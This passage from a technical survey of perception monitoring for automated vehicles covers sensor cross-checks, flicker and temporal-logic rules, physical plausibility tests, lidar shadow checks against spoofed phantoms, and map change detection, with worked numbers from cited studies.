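These are the right results, but three static scenes can't give an error rate. Both channels used the same type of neural network, and the distances on both lists came from the lidar camera, so a distance error would affect both. The published algorithm also doesn't require one-to-one pairs. If two pedestrians stand close together and the camera misses one, both lidar entries can match the same camera entry.

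### Timing errors and bad gates

The gate has to be wide enough for ordinary noise and narrow enough to keep different objects apart. In each row below, one pedestrian stands 40 m ahead when the camera takes its image.

| Situation | Camera (m) | Lidar (m) | Gate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 40.2 | 39.9 | 1 m | Paired |
| Lidar list 0.1 s newer, not corrected | 40.2 | 38.4 | 1 m | Not paired (false disagreement) |
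| Lidar list 0.1 s newer, not corrected | 40.2 | 38.4 | 3 m | Paired |
| Camera misses the pedestrian and reports a phantom | 42.5 | 39.9 | 3 m | Paired (two errors hidden) |

With 0.2 m of noise in each channel, a 1 m gate almost always pairs a pedestrian correctly, but it fails in 96% of comparisons when there is an uncorrected delay of 0.1 s. Widening the gate to 3 m would hide both the delay and the two errors in the last row, so it's better to correct the clock.

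Some checks match objects by overlap instead of distance, for example by requiring an intersection over union of at least 0.5. This threshold is much stricter for small objects. Seen from above, two boxes around a 4.5 m long car still match if one is shifted lengthwise by 1.5 m, while two 0.6 m long boxes around a pedestrian match only if the shift is at most 0.2 m.

The pattern of unpaired entries can help identify the cause. If all stationary objects ahead are shifted by the same distance, a clock error is likely. If the sideways shift grows with distance, a calibration error is more likely. If each list has a single unpaired entry and the two are a few metres apart, they may be one object with a wrong position.

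### A radar phantom or a camera miss?

Suppose the radar reports an object in the lane at 40 m and the camera list has no entry there. To work out which channel is more likely to be wrong, we need four rates. Say that:

- a pedestrian is in this part of the lane in 1% of frames;
- the radar detects 90% of these pedestrians;
- the camera misses 5% of the pedestrians whom the radar detects;
- the radar reports a phantom in 0.2% of the frames in which the lane is empty.

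In 100,000 frames, a pedestrian is present in 1,000. The radar detects 900 of them, and the camera misses 45 of those. In the other 99,000 frames, the radar reports 198 phantoms, and we can assume that the camera almost never reports the same one. The odds are therefore

real pedestrian : phantom = (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.05) : (0.99 × 0.002) = 45 : 198

so the probability that a pedestrian is there is 45/243, or 19%. It depends heavily on the conditions:

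| Change to the example | Camera misses | Radar phantoms | Probability of a real pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 198 | 19% |
| In the dark, the camera misses 40% | 360 | 198 | 65% |
| Under a metal bridge, the radar reports phantoms in 2% of empty frames | 45 | 1,980 | 2% |
| On a quiet road, a pedestrian is present in 0.01% of frames | 0.45 | 200 | 0.2% |

A fixed rule such as "trust the camera" would be reasonable on the quiet road but dangerous in the dark. The rates must also describe the right cases, because if camera and radar tend to miss the same people, the camera misses a smaller share of the pedestrians the radar detects than of pedestrians overall.

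The software can also look for more evidence at the location of the radar return. Suppose raw lidar points appear at 40 m in 99% of cases when a pedestrian is there and in 1% of cases when the lane is empty. If the software finds such points, the probability of a real pedestrian rises from 19% to 96%. If it finds none, the probability falls to 0.2%.

If a pedestrian is missing from both lists, neither list gives the software a location to check. If the camera also misses 5% of the 100 pedestrians the radar misses, this happens in 5 of the 100,000 frames, and the comparison passes each time. Phantoms are also easier to notice during testing, because the car brakes or swerves for no reason, whereas a miss may have no visible effect until an accident.

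### Other sources of candidates

A check needs candidates, places where an object might be, to find objects missing from the main list. A second camera can supply them. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, ran the same detector on both images of a stereo camera. They used the disparity, the sideways shift of each point between the two views, to move every box from the right image to its place in the left one. If no box in the left image overlaps the moved box by at least 50%, the detector may have missed an object there. They also took candidates from a tracker's predictions of where objects detected earlier should be now.

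Many candidates are wrong. The detection in the right image may itself be a phantom, or a nearer object may hide the real one in the left image. Ramanagopal and colleagues therefore trained a filter on properties such as a candidate's size, position, confidence and overlap with other boxes. They trained the filter and the detectors only on images from a video game, then tested them on KITTI, a dataset of real drives. The table gives the average precision for cars, which is 1 if every real miss ranks above every false candidate:

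| Detector | Second camera, all candidates | Second camera, filtered | Tracker, all candidates | Tracker, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| RRC | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

For RRC, the most accurate detector of the three, the tracker led to 1,335 flags and the second camera to 1,509, but only 493 were the same, so using both finds more than using either alone. The scores measure how well the filter sorts the candidates, so a missed car that never became a candidate doesn't lower them. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't flag an object that the detector never finds.

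Raw lidar data can supply candidates without an object detector. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, divide the ground around the car into cells. Each lidar point from something other than the road raises the probability P that its cell is occupied. The software then calculates two quantities:

- η(o) is the highest P in the area covered by a listed object o. If it is low, o is probably a phantom.
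- κ(c) is P for a cell c that no listed object covers, and 0 for any other cell. If it is high, the list probably lacks an object.

If the list places the pedestrian at 46 m instead of 40 m, the check reports both a phantom at 46 m and a miss at 40 m. The check can miss small errors because the software enlarges each object's area by a margin to allow for noise. With cells 0.2 m wide and a margin of 0.2 m, it is certain to detect a shift only if the shift exceeds √2 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.57 m plus an allowance for uncertainty about the object's edges. The check also works less well when the list places an object too near, but that error makes the car drive more cautiously.

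This method depends on removing points that belong to the road. If the software removes too few, the empty road looks occupied, and if it removes too many, pedestrians disappear. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) first keeps every point clearly above the road and low enough for the car to hit. Two neural networks then help classify the doubtful points. They can add points to the obstacles but can't remove any that the height rule kept, so a network error can't delete a clearly visible pedestrian.

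Buerkle and colleagues also checked whether lidar provides enough data for this. In the Lyft driving dataset, more than 99.8% of the relevant objects contained more than two lidar points, and the few with none were completely hidden. They put their monitor's miss rate below 0.2% and its false-positive rate below 2%. The false-positive rate may still be too high for a car, because false alarms in 2% of frames would mean one every 5 s at ten frames a second.

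### A simple lidar detector as an independent check

A checker can be much simpler than the perception system it checks, because it only needs to establish that something is in the way. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) analyse Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm that uses geometry instead of a trained network, to find the conditions under which it is guaranteed to detect an obstacle.

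The algorithm follows the lidar beams upwards, from those that hit the road near the car to those that reach further. It calculates the slope of the line between each pair of neighbouring points. On a flat road the slope is close to zero. If it changes by more than 10°, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

Suppose the lidar is 2.18 m above the road, one beam hits the road at 38 m, and each following beam points 0.3° higher. The next two beams hit the pedestrian at 40 m, at heights of 0.10 and 0.31 m. The slope from the road to the first of these points is only 2.7°, which could be a slight rise in the road. The line between the two points on the pedestrian is vertical, so the slope jumps to 90° and the algorithm detects an obstacle. Two beams on an upright obstacle are always enough to detect it, and the beam spacing determines how tall it has to be. With the lidar used for the Waymo Open Dataset,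 the required height was below 0.5 m at all distances up to 75 m.

The guarantee holds only if every beam returns a usable signal, which fog, rain, smoke or a very dark or shiny surface can prevent. The obstacle also has to be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 10 cm at 40 m. At least one beam has to hit the road in front of the obstacle, which rules out anything closer than 6.7 m. A person lying on the road far ahead may be too low for the guarantee to apply.

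Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from the Waymo dataset. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that could have collided with the car. An automatic comparison accepted 7,402 detections and left 163 possible misses, which the researchers examined by hand. They found no real misses. They attributed 153 cases to labels that were too large or misplaced, and in the other 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into several boxes.

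If the 7,565 obstacles were independent, this would put the miss rate below 0.04% with 95% confidence. But the same vehicles appear in many successive frames, so the evidence is weaker than that. The test also left out bad weather and did not count false alarms. It accepted distances that were too long by up to 10 cm plus 5%, which is 2.1 m at 40 m and exceeds the 1 m margin kept by the planner in the running example.

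In *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the same algorithm runs alongside Apollo and checks whether an object on Apollo's list covers each obstacle the algorithm finds. If none does and the car could hit the obstacle before it can stop, the car brakes. The researchers ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle, and deleted the vehicle from Apollo's list in a third of them. They had calculated that the check could prevent a collision at up to 17.71 m/s. At starting speeds below this limit, the results with the vehicle deleted were the same as when the car braked from the start.

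The limit corresponds to guaranteed detection at only about 21 m, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 m. The guarantee must hold for the rear of a car, 0.75 m high, even when the beams fall in the least favourable places. The simulations also tested only misses by Apollo, and the car doesn't brake if the lidar misses the vehicle too.

The air taxi landing system in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* uses a similar detector. It also compares the lidar's distance reading with the expected distance to the landing pad. If the reading is shorter, something is on the pad.

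### Using other cars and roadside sensors

All these sources are on the vehicle, so a bus that blocks their view can hide a pedestrian from all of them. A camera across the street may still see the pedestrian. *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, by Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, proposes a monitor that would collect the object lists that connected cars and roadside sensors send by radio. Pedestrians' phones could also send their locations. The monitor would merge all this into a common model of the scene and compare each car's list with it.

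The proposal has no test results yet. Castelino and colleagues plan to simulate traffic, delete objects from some of the lists and check whether the monitor detects the deletions. A monitor outside the car would be independent of the car's computer, but it would have less information about the car's perception system and might respond too late. With a delay of 0.5 s, the car in the running example would travel 7.5 m before the warning arrived.

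Matching also becomes harder. If a roadside camera reports the pedestrian in map coordinates and the car's estimate of its own position is off by 2 m, the pedestrian will appear 2 m from where the car's sensors place them. The monitor also has to account for what each car could have seen. Otherwise it would report a perception fault when a car misses the pedestrian behind the bus, although the warning would still be useful to the planner.

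### When should the car brake?

Whether the car should brake for an unmatched object depends on the probability p that the object is real. Braking has the lower expected cost when

p × cost of a collision > (1 − p) × cost of braking for nothing

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary emergency stop, the car should brake whenever p is above about 0.1%. In the radar example, p is above that in every row, even the quiet road. But the first row has 243 unmatched radar returns in 100,000 frames, so at ten frames a second the car would brake every 41 s on average, four times out of five unnecessarily. Each stop would then be more harmful than assumed, because drivers behind may not expect it. Treating phantoms as a matter of comfort, as Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues do, is hard to defend when the result is repeated emergency stops in traffic.

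More evidence helps if it arrives in time. If the car braked only when lidar points confirmed the radar return, it would stop about once every 3.6 minutes, and 96% of these stops would be for a real pedestrian. But it would ignore one in 100 of the pedestrians whom the radar had detected and the camera had missed. Each extra frame used to look for evidence counts towards the 8 frames that the planner in the running example can lose.

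The car can also react only to disagreements that affect safety. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) proposes generating several plausible scenes after a failure, such as one with a pedestrian and one without, and estimating the risk in each. The car would then react strongly to a possible pedestrian in its lane, but may not need to react to one behind a barrier.

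Removing an object from the list requires stronger evidence than adding one, because wrongly removing a real pedestrian can cause a collision. In *Perception Simplex*, the lidar check can make the car brake for an obstacle that Apollo has missed, but it never removes an object from Apollo's list. The car therefore still reacts to Apollo's phantoms, and it can also brake for phantoms from the lidar check. In one simulated drive without injected faults, Bansal and colleagues found some additional braking, but false detections by the lidar check had little effect on the car's speed.

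## Checking detections over time

A car can compare a sensor's latest object list with its earlier ones, even if no other sensor covers the same spot. If an entry appears, vanishes or changes class between nearby frames without a physical cause, it is flickering, and at least one of the lists is wrong.

### Linking detections into tracks

As with lists from two sensors, the check must first pair the entries. A tracker does this by giving each object an identifier and keeping that identifier from list to list.

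*Time-Dynamic Estimates of the Reliability of Deep Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Maag, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2019) describes a simple tracker for networks that assign a class to every pixel. It tracks segments, which are connected areas of one class. The tracker shifts each segment by the distance it moved between the last two frames and looks for a segment of the same class that overlaps the new position. If it finds none, it accepts one that is close enough. For a segment that has been missing for a few frames, it fits a straight line to the earlier positions and searches where the line leads. Any segment still unmatched gets a new identifier.

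The same steps work for an object list. If the pedestrian appears in the list at 40 m and then at 38.5 m, the predicted next distance is 37 m, and an entry at 37.2 m continues the track. If there is no entry near 37 m, the next step is to check whether the pedestrian could have gone out of sight.

A previously detected pedestrian can be missing from a new detection list without a perception error for two reasons: the pedestrian has left the sensor's field of view, or something nearer is in the way. For example, a van 2 m wide and 20 m away hides a strip about 4 m wide at 40 m. If the pedestrian's predicted position is inside that strip, the check passes. If it is in plain view, the check fails on the first list without the pedestrian. New entries can be tested in the same way, by checking whether the object could have come from the edge of the view or from behind something.

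However, the check takes the van from the same object list. If the van is a false detection, the check raises no alarm when the detector misses the pedestrian. If the van is real but missing from the list, the check raises an alarm about the pedestrian, although the detector's mistake was missing the van.

### The flicker rule

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, propose model assertions, short functions that examine a model's inputs and outputs and report likely errors. For errors over time, a developer supplies three things:

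- Id, a function that returns an identifier for each output, such as its track number.
- Attrs, a function that returns the attributes that should stay the same for one identifier, such as the class.
- T, a time threshold in seconds. No identifier should appear or disappear for less than T.

The software turns these into checks. One fails if outputs with the same identifier have different attributes. Another allows each identifier at most one transition, meaning one appearance or disappearance, in any window of T seconds. Suppose T is 1 s and the car produces ten lists a second:

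| What happens to the entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Long present, absent for 0.2 s, present again | Fails when the entry returns |
| Long present, absent for 1.5 s, present again | Passes |
| Long present, then absent for good | Passes |
| Long absent, present for 0.2 s, absent again | Fails when the entry vanishes |

This rule finds short gaps, but the planner in the running example can tolerate up to 8 missed frames, so only longer gaps are dangerous. The alarm also comes after the gap has ended. A car that has to react when its detector loses a pedestrian therefore also needs the test for unexplained disappearances.

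Kang and colleagues tried the rule on street video, using a detector trained on still images. They checked 50 random cases in which the rule had fired by hand, and found that the detector had made a mistake in 96% of them. For a related rule about objects that appear too briefly, the detector had made a mistake in 88% of the sampled cases. In the remaining cases the detector was right, but the identifiers were wrong. Every alarm in both samples was correct if those count as errors too.

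Some of the errors involved boxes with very high confidence, around the 94th percentile, which a monitor that flags low confidence would have missed. Kang and colleagues filled the gaps automatically from neighbouring frames and retrained the detector, mostly on frames that the flicker rule had flagged. The detector's accuracy score rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without any new human labels.

These precision figures show how often an alarm is right, but not how many errors the rule misses. The rule needs a high frame rate. Kang and colleagues did not use it on nuScenes, a driving dataset with two labelled frames a second, because the frames were too far apart. At that rate, the car in the running example would travel 7.5 m between lists.

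### A requirement in temporal logic

Engineers can program each rule separately or write the rules in a formal language that a general-purpose program evaluates. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always" and "in the previous frame". Timed Quality Temporal Logic adapts temporal logic to object lists, so that a formula can refer to every object in a frame and its identifier, class and confidence.

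Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, use an extension of this logic to require consistent detections. In slightly simplified notation, the requirement is

∀ id₁: (P(id₁) > 0.8 ∧ inside(id₁)) ⇒ previous ∃ id₂: (id₂ = id₁ ∧ P(id₂) > 0.7)

P is the confidence, and "inside" means that the box is well away from the edges of the image. If an object on the current list is inside and has a confidence above 0.8, it must also have been on the previous list with a confidence above 0.7.

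PerceMon, their monitoring program, stores recent frames in a buffer that is just long enough for the formula, which here means two frames. When a new list arrives, the program goes through its entries one by one. For each entry that meets the conditions on the left, it searches the previous list for the same identifier. The requirement fails if this search fails for any entry. For a pedestrian in the middle of the image, the results are:

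| Confidence on the previous list | Confidence on the current list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.85 | Passes |
| 0.60 | 0.85 | Fails |
| Not on the list | 0.85 | Fails |
| 0.85 | Not on the list | Passes |

The last row is dangerous because the formula checks only the objects on the current list, so it misses a pedestrian who has just vanished from it. To catch the disappearance at once, an engineer has to reverse the formula so that every confident entry on the previous list must have a counterpart on the current one. The third row can be a false alarm, because the formula makes an exception only for objects at the edges of the image, and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van also appears in the middle.

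A formula can also refer to later frames, but then the program has to wait for them. The car in the running example travels 1.5 m during each frame of waiting. In a driving simulator, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the evaluation itself took less than a millisecond per frame with ten objects. They measured only computing time, so the experiment does not show how many perception errors the formula would find.

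### Class changes and the Tempe crash

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) presents Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, which adds geometric conditions, such as whether two boxes overlap. One requirement in the paper is that a new object receives a class within 1 s and keeps that class until the object disappears.

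They tested this on six successive images from the KITTI dataset, treating them as 0.04 s apart. A detector classified object 2 as cyclist, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist, pedestrian and cyclist, so the requirement failed. At least the change in the fifth image looks like a mix-up of identifiers, which the researchers had assigned by hand, rather than a detector error. The box labelled object 2 in that image almost coincides with the box labelled object 3 in the fourth. They acknowledge that some objects in the data are not tracked correctly.

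A check based on identifiers can't distinguish such a mix-up from a real class change. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore suggest matching objects by the overlap of their boxes when reliable identifiers aren't available. They also suggest loosening the requirement so that the class has to be right in only four out of five frames.

A class change can matter even if the planner brakes the same way for cyclists and pedestrians, because the class also affects where the car expects an object to go. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Hekmatnejad and colleagues report that different sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not settle on one class, so the vehicle could not predict the pedestrian's path.

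A class change does more damage if it also erases the object's history. This happens in any tracker that links only entries of the same class, because the new class starts a new track. Suppose a pedestrian 4 m to the side of the car's path walks towards it at 1.5 m/s. The pedestrian will reach the path in 2.7 s, at the same time as the car. To predict this, the car has to estimate the walking speed from successive positions. If each position has noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, a speed estimate from two lists has a standard deviation of 2.8 m/s, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. With ten lists, the standard deviation falls to about 0.2 m/s.

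Each time the tracker discards an object's past positions, the car needs about a second to recover a good estimate of its motion. If the class changes every second, the car loses the estimate as soon as it has one. If the planner treats new objects as stationary, it will predict that the pedestrian stays 4 m to the side, and the car won't brake. It's safer to keep the past positions when only the class changes, and to report the class change separately.

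### Does history reveal an error in the current frame?

Flicker shows that at least one of several lists is wrong, but not whether the error is in the current list, which the planner uses. Researchers have tested whether a second model can predict errors in the current list, with or without earlier frames. They often report the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random faulty case above a random sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

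Maag and colleagues used the history of each segment to predict whether it was a phantom, meaning it overlapped no real object of its class. For every frame, they recorded the segment's size and position and how evenly the network had spread its probabilities over the classes. The AUROC reached 0.86 on synthetic videos and 0.89 on KITTI. Only a few KITTI frames had human labels, so they also used a stronger network's output as substitute labels. The method did better than an earlier single-frame method, but some of the improvement came from better prediction models. It can't flag missed objects, because they have no segment.

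A single frame can also provide evidence that a detector is performing poorly. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, trained a model to recognise frames in which a detector of people and cars was unusually inaccurate. The model used only the detector's internal activations for the current frame. Its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90 on new images from the dataset used for training, but 0.59 to 0.86 on a different dataset. The detector's average confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. On KITTI, average confidence had an AUROC below 0.4, so the detector tended to be more confident in the frames where it did worse.

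A follow-up, *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), estimates accuracy over a sliding window of frames. On datasets not used for training, it reached true-positive rates of 88% to 95% at a false-positive rate of 5%. But average accuracy over a window can be good even if the detector misses a pedestrian in the last frame.

The most direct test of history is in *TRIM*, which compares monitors that differ only in how many frames they use. The monitor reads activations inside a lidar detector and predicts whether the detector has missed any road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car. This happened in about 15% of the test frames. The false-alarm rate is the share of the other frames that the monitor flags:

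| Activations used | Share of frames with a miss that the monitor finds | False-alarm rate, one frame | False-alarm rate, four frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two early layers | 80% | 53.5% | 50.2% |
| Two early layers | 95% | 81.8% | 75.9% |
| All three layers | 95% | 82.6% | 82.7% |

With two layers, using history lowered the false-alarm rate slightly. With all three, using four frames instead of one improved the overall ranking slightly, raising the AUROC from 0.679 to 0.692, but did not reduce false alarms at the 95% setting. Using eight frames lowered the false-alarm rate at that setting to 77.4%. In 1,000 frames at the 80% setting, the two-layer monitor with four frames would correctly flag 122 frames and wrongly flag about 425, compared with 453 wrongly flagged without history. Fewer than one in four alarms would be correct. The paper therefore recommends the monitor only as a supplement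 to other evidence.

The test doesn't support the idea that adding earlier frames makes a weak monitor reliable. It also doesn't rule out a larger benefit from checking for flicker itself, because the monitor uses activations and does not track individual objects. The frames were also 0.5 s apart, so a detection gap of one or two frames at ten lists a second could fall between them.

The monitor could also predict a miss 1.5 s ahead almost as well as one in the current frame (AUROC 0.687 versus 0.692). One possible reason, according to the paper, is that errors persist. If so, the detector's misses often continue from frame to frame and cause little flicker.

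### Steady errors look consistent

A detector's overall miss rate doesn't show how long its misses last. Each of these three detectors misses pedestrians in 10% of frames:

| How misses occur | Disappearances per second at ten lists a second | Probability of eight misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 0.9 | 0.1⁸, or 1 in 100 million |
| Each continues into the next frame with probability 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9⁷, or about 5% |
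| Always the same 10% of pedestrians | 0 | 10% |

Among these detectors, the more dangerous ones flicker less, so engineers who chose between them by counting flicker alarms would pick the most dangerous one. A low flicker count is evidence of accuracy only if something else rules out persistent errors.

With T at 1 s, the flicker rule also misses the 39% of gaps in the second row that last ten frames or more. The test for unexplained disappearances catches the start of every gap, as long as the pedestrian was on an earlier list. Neither test can work in the third row, because there is no earlier detection.

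The same applies to the other kinds of error. If the list always labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, the class never changes. An object reported with a constant position error of 6 m still moves smoothly from frame to frame. A phantom that stays in place for 19 s, like the one described earlier, behaves as a real object would.

### When a tracker hides the flicker

Many systems remove flicker before the planner receives the detections. *ALBIREO* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) describes a video detection system that fills short gaps. If the detector misses an object that it recently detected with enough confidence, the system outputs a box predicted by a Kalman filter. It does this for at most two detector frames in a row, because longer limits left outdated boxes in the output. In tests on dashcam videos, filling the gaps raised the accuracy score to 0.617, from between 0.572 and 0.578.

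Filling gaps in detection with predicted boxes is useful for a planner, since a missed pedestrian is usually still there. But a check that reads the smoothed list cannot find the gaps. In tests by Taherin and colleagues, a predicted box also kept the confidence of the last real detection, so even the scores would look normal.

With the same limit in the running example, a gap of one or two lists would not show in the tracker's output. A longer gap would show 0.2 s late, after the car had travelled another 3 m, and would have used up 2 of the 8 frames the planner can spare. The check should therefore use the detector's list, before any smoothing. If only the tracker's output is available, the tracker has to mark which entries are detections and which are predictions.

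## Testing detections against physics, scene geometry and maps

An error that never changes can pass every comparison with earlier object lists, even if the listed object is impossible or very unlikely, such as a pedestrian 3 m tall or a car inside a building. Plausibility checks look for such objects by comparing the object list with physical limits, the geometry of the scene and a map.

### Speed, acceleration and turning

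The monitor that Buerkle and colleagues built around a lidar grid also tests how each object has moved between two lists. From the changes in speed and heading, it calculates the object's acceleration and turn rate, and from these it predicts the new position. After allowing for measurement error, it reports implausible motion if:

- the object speeds up or brakes at more than 7 m/s²,
- it turns faster than 90° in 0.2 s, or
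- the predicted and reported positions are too far apart.

The allowance for measurement error matters more than the limits. If each speed has an error margin of 1 m/s, the difference between two speeds has a margin of √2 × 1 = 1.4 m/s. With lists 0.1 s apart, the check therefore detects a sudden speed error only if it exceeds 7 × 0.1 + 1.4 = 2.1 m/s. This threshold corresponds to an acceleration of 21 m/s², so a car braking hard at 9 m/s² does not cause a false alarm.

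A constant error in speed is harder to find. Suppose every list gives a speed of 3 m/s for a pedestrian who is standing still. The calculated acceleration is zero, and the predicted position is off by only 0.3 m after 0.1 s, which is about the size of ordinary measurement error. After 0.5 s it is off by 1.5 m, so comparing lists further apart in time helps.

Buerkle and colleagues tested the monitor in simulated streets by adding errors to correct object lists. These are roughly the smallest errors it found reliably, with grid cells 0.5 m wide:

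| Error | Lidar grid | Motion history |
|---|---|---|
| Constant position error | 0.7 m | Not detectable |
| Occasional position error | 0.7 m | 0.4 m |
| Constant speed error | Not detectable | 6 m/s |
| Occasional speed error | Not detectable | 2 m/s |

The two checks complement each other, but they still miss constant speed errors of 3 m/s. The researchers wanted to detect errors of this size, which is a typical difference in speed between a standing and a moving pedestrian.

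The monitor can run on a low-power processor, where the grid took 18 ms per list and the motion check took 13 ms for about 30 objects. The motion check's false-alarm rate stayed below 0.5%. If that rate applies to each object separately, 30 objects at ten lists a second could produce up to 1.5 false alarms a second.

### Size and contact with the ground

On a flat road, a single camera image is enough to estimate how far away and how tall an object is. Let h be the camera's height above the road and f its focal length in pixels. If an object touches the road v pixels below the horizon and its box is s pixels tall, then

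distance Z = f·h / v and height = s·Z / f

If a camera is 1.5 m above the ground and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a foot point 50 pixels below the horizon is 1,000 × 1.5 / 50 = 30 m away. An object whose box is 60 pixels tall at that distance is 60 × 30 / 1,000 = 1.8 m tall, which is plausible for a pedestrian.

The calculation depends heavily on where the software assumes the horizon to be. A pitch error of 1° moves the horizon by 1,000 × tan 1° = 17.5 pixels:

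| Actual camera pitch | Foot point below assumed horizon | Estimated distance | Estimated height |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 50 pixels | 30 m | 1.8 m |
| 1° further down | 32.5 pixels | 46 m | 2.8 m |
| 1° further up | 67.5 pixels | 22 m | 1.3 m |

Braking tips the camera down, so the car overestimates distances when accuracy matters. For the pedestrian 40 m ahead in the running example, the same tilt gives an estimated distance of 75 m and an estimated height of 3.4 m. A road that rises by 1° in front of the car has the same effect. In both cases, a limit on pedestrian height would reject a real person.

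The software can often recognise this problem, because a tilt affects every object in the image. If all the pedestrians come out too tall, the assumed horizon is probably wrong. The software can also avoid the problem by taking the distance from the lidar. The pedestrian's box is 45 pixels tall, so the estimated height is 45 × 40 / 1,000 = 1.8 m whatever the camera's pitch.

Even with a correct horizon, size limits catch only large errors, because people differ in height. A box 45 pixels tall could contain a 1.2 m child at 27 m or a 2 m adult at 44 m. The limits can also come from data, as in a monitor described by Ferreira and colleagues that learns which box sizes are normal in each part of the image.

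A lidar distance can also be used to test whether a detected person is touching the ground. The bottom of the box is h − v·Z/f above the road. If the box ends 10 pixels below the horizon and the lidar distance is 40 m, the bottom is 1.5 − 10 × 40 / 1,000 = 1.1 m above the road. The camera channel may have detected a picture of a person on the side of a bus, but a real pedestrian whose legs are hidden behind a parked car would give the same result. The check therefore has to rule out an object in front of the person before it treats them as floating.

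### The shadow behind a solid object

A solid object blocks the lidar's pulses, so there should be an area behind it with no measurements. For an object of height h at distance d and a lidar at height H, similar triangles give the length of this shadow on flat ground:

l = d·h / (H − h)

If the lidar is 2.2 m above the road, a 1.2 m tall child 8 m away casts a shadow 8 × 1.2 / (2.2 − 1.2) = 9.6 m long. The shadow of an object taller than the lidar extends to the end of the sensor's range.

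*Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) looks for shadows behind detected objects to find phantoms created by an attacker who fires laser pulses into the lidar. In 120 scenes from KITTI, a dataset of real drives, 597 of 607 real objects had shadows behind them. Pedestrians lacked a clear shadow most often (4 of 45). If a person stands directly in front of a car, for example, it is unclear which of them casts the shadow.

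The assumed attacker can add up to 200 points, about as many as a real pedestrian produces in KITTI. The lidar keeps only the strongest return from each pulse, so every false point also removes a real point behind it. But between 5 and 10 m from the car, the lidar records about 860 points on each 2 m × 2 m patch of empty road, so the attacker cannot remove enough of them to imitate a full shadow.

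The check computes the expected shadow behind each listed object and searches it for points up to 0.2 m above the ground. Points near the middle of the shadow or just behind the object get the most weight, because points at the edges are often noise. The check flags the object if the weighted score is too high.

In 600 KITTI scenes with an artificial car, pedestrian or cyclist 5 to 8 m ahead, the check flagged 94% of the phantoms and 6.9% of the real objects. It missed phantoms where the lidar had recorded no ground points. It wrongly flagged real objects when a larger object behind them put points into the expected shadow.

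Hau and colleagues put the check's useful range at 10 m, because ground points further away are so sparse that an attacker could imitate a shadow with 200 false points. This is much less than the 26 m that the car in the running example needs to stop. The check could cancel braking for a phantom that suddenly appears close to the car, but with such an attacker it could not confirm that the pedestrian at 40 m is real.

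Shadows can also reveal missed objects. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) describes a method that searches lidar data for empty regions and then looks for the obstacle causing each one. The software can therefore check places where the object list has no entry. However, a puddle can leave a similar gap by reflecting the pulses away from the sensor.

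### Maps as a check, and checking the map

Many driverless cars carry a high-definition map of lanes, crosswalks and road edges. If the software places a detected car inside a building, that position is probably wrong. If a car appears to drive against the direction of its lane, the software may have confused its front and rear.

These tests require the car to know its own position and heading on the map. *RTMap* (2025) describes a system that estimates both by aligning what the cameras show with the map. On a dataset of city drives, the system's heading error exceeded 0.71° in 10% of cases. An error of that size shifts the mapped position of an object 40 m away by 0.5 m sideways, enough to place a pedestrian in the road who is actually at the edge of the pavement.

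The map may also be out of date. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, collected 1,043 recordings from driverless cars in six North American cities, including over 200 with real changes to lanes or crosswalks. They divided each city into 30 m × 30 m squares. Over five months, about 7 in 1,000 squares changed in Pittsburgh and 0.7 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. At any given moment, the chance of a car meeting a changed square was about 1 in 18,000, or about one every 540 km if the car enters a new square every 30 m. These figures exclude temporary changes such as roadworks, which are far more common.

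To detect changes, Lambert and Hays trained a neural network to compare the camera image with a picture of the map drawn from the same viewpoint. Real changes were too rare to train on, so they created artificial ones by altering correct maps, for example by deleting a crosswalk. The network's accuracy, averaged over changed and unchanged scenes with equal weight, was 84% for artificial changes but only 72% for real ones. Guessing would give 50%. The network recognised 67% of the real changes and wrongly reported a change in 22% of unchanged scenes. With one changed square in 18,000, only about one alarm in 6,000 would be correct if the car judged each square from a single image. Lambert and Hays consider the method not yet accurate enough to use on a vehicle.

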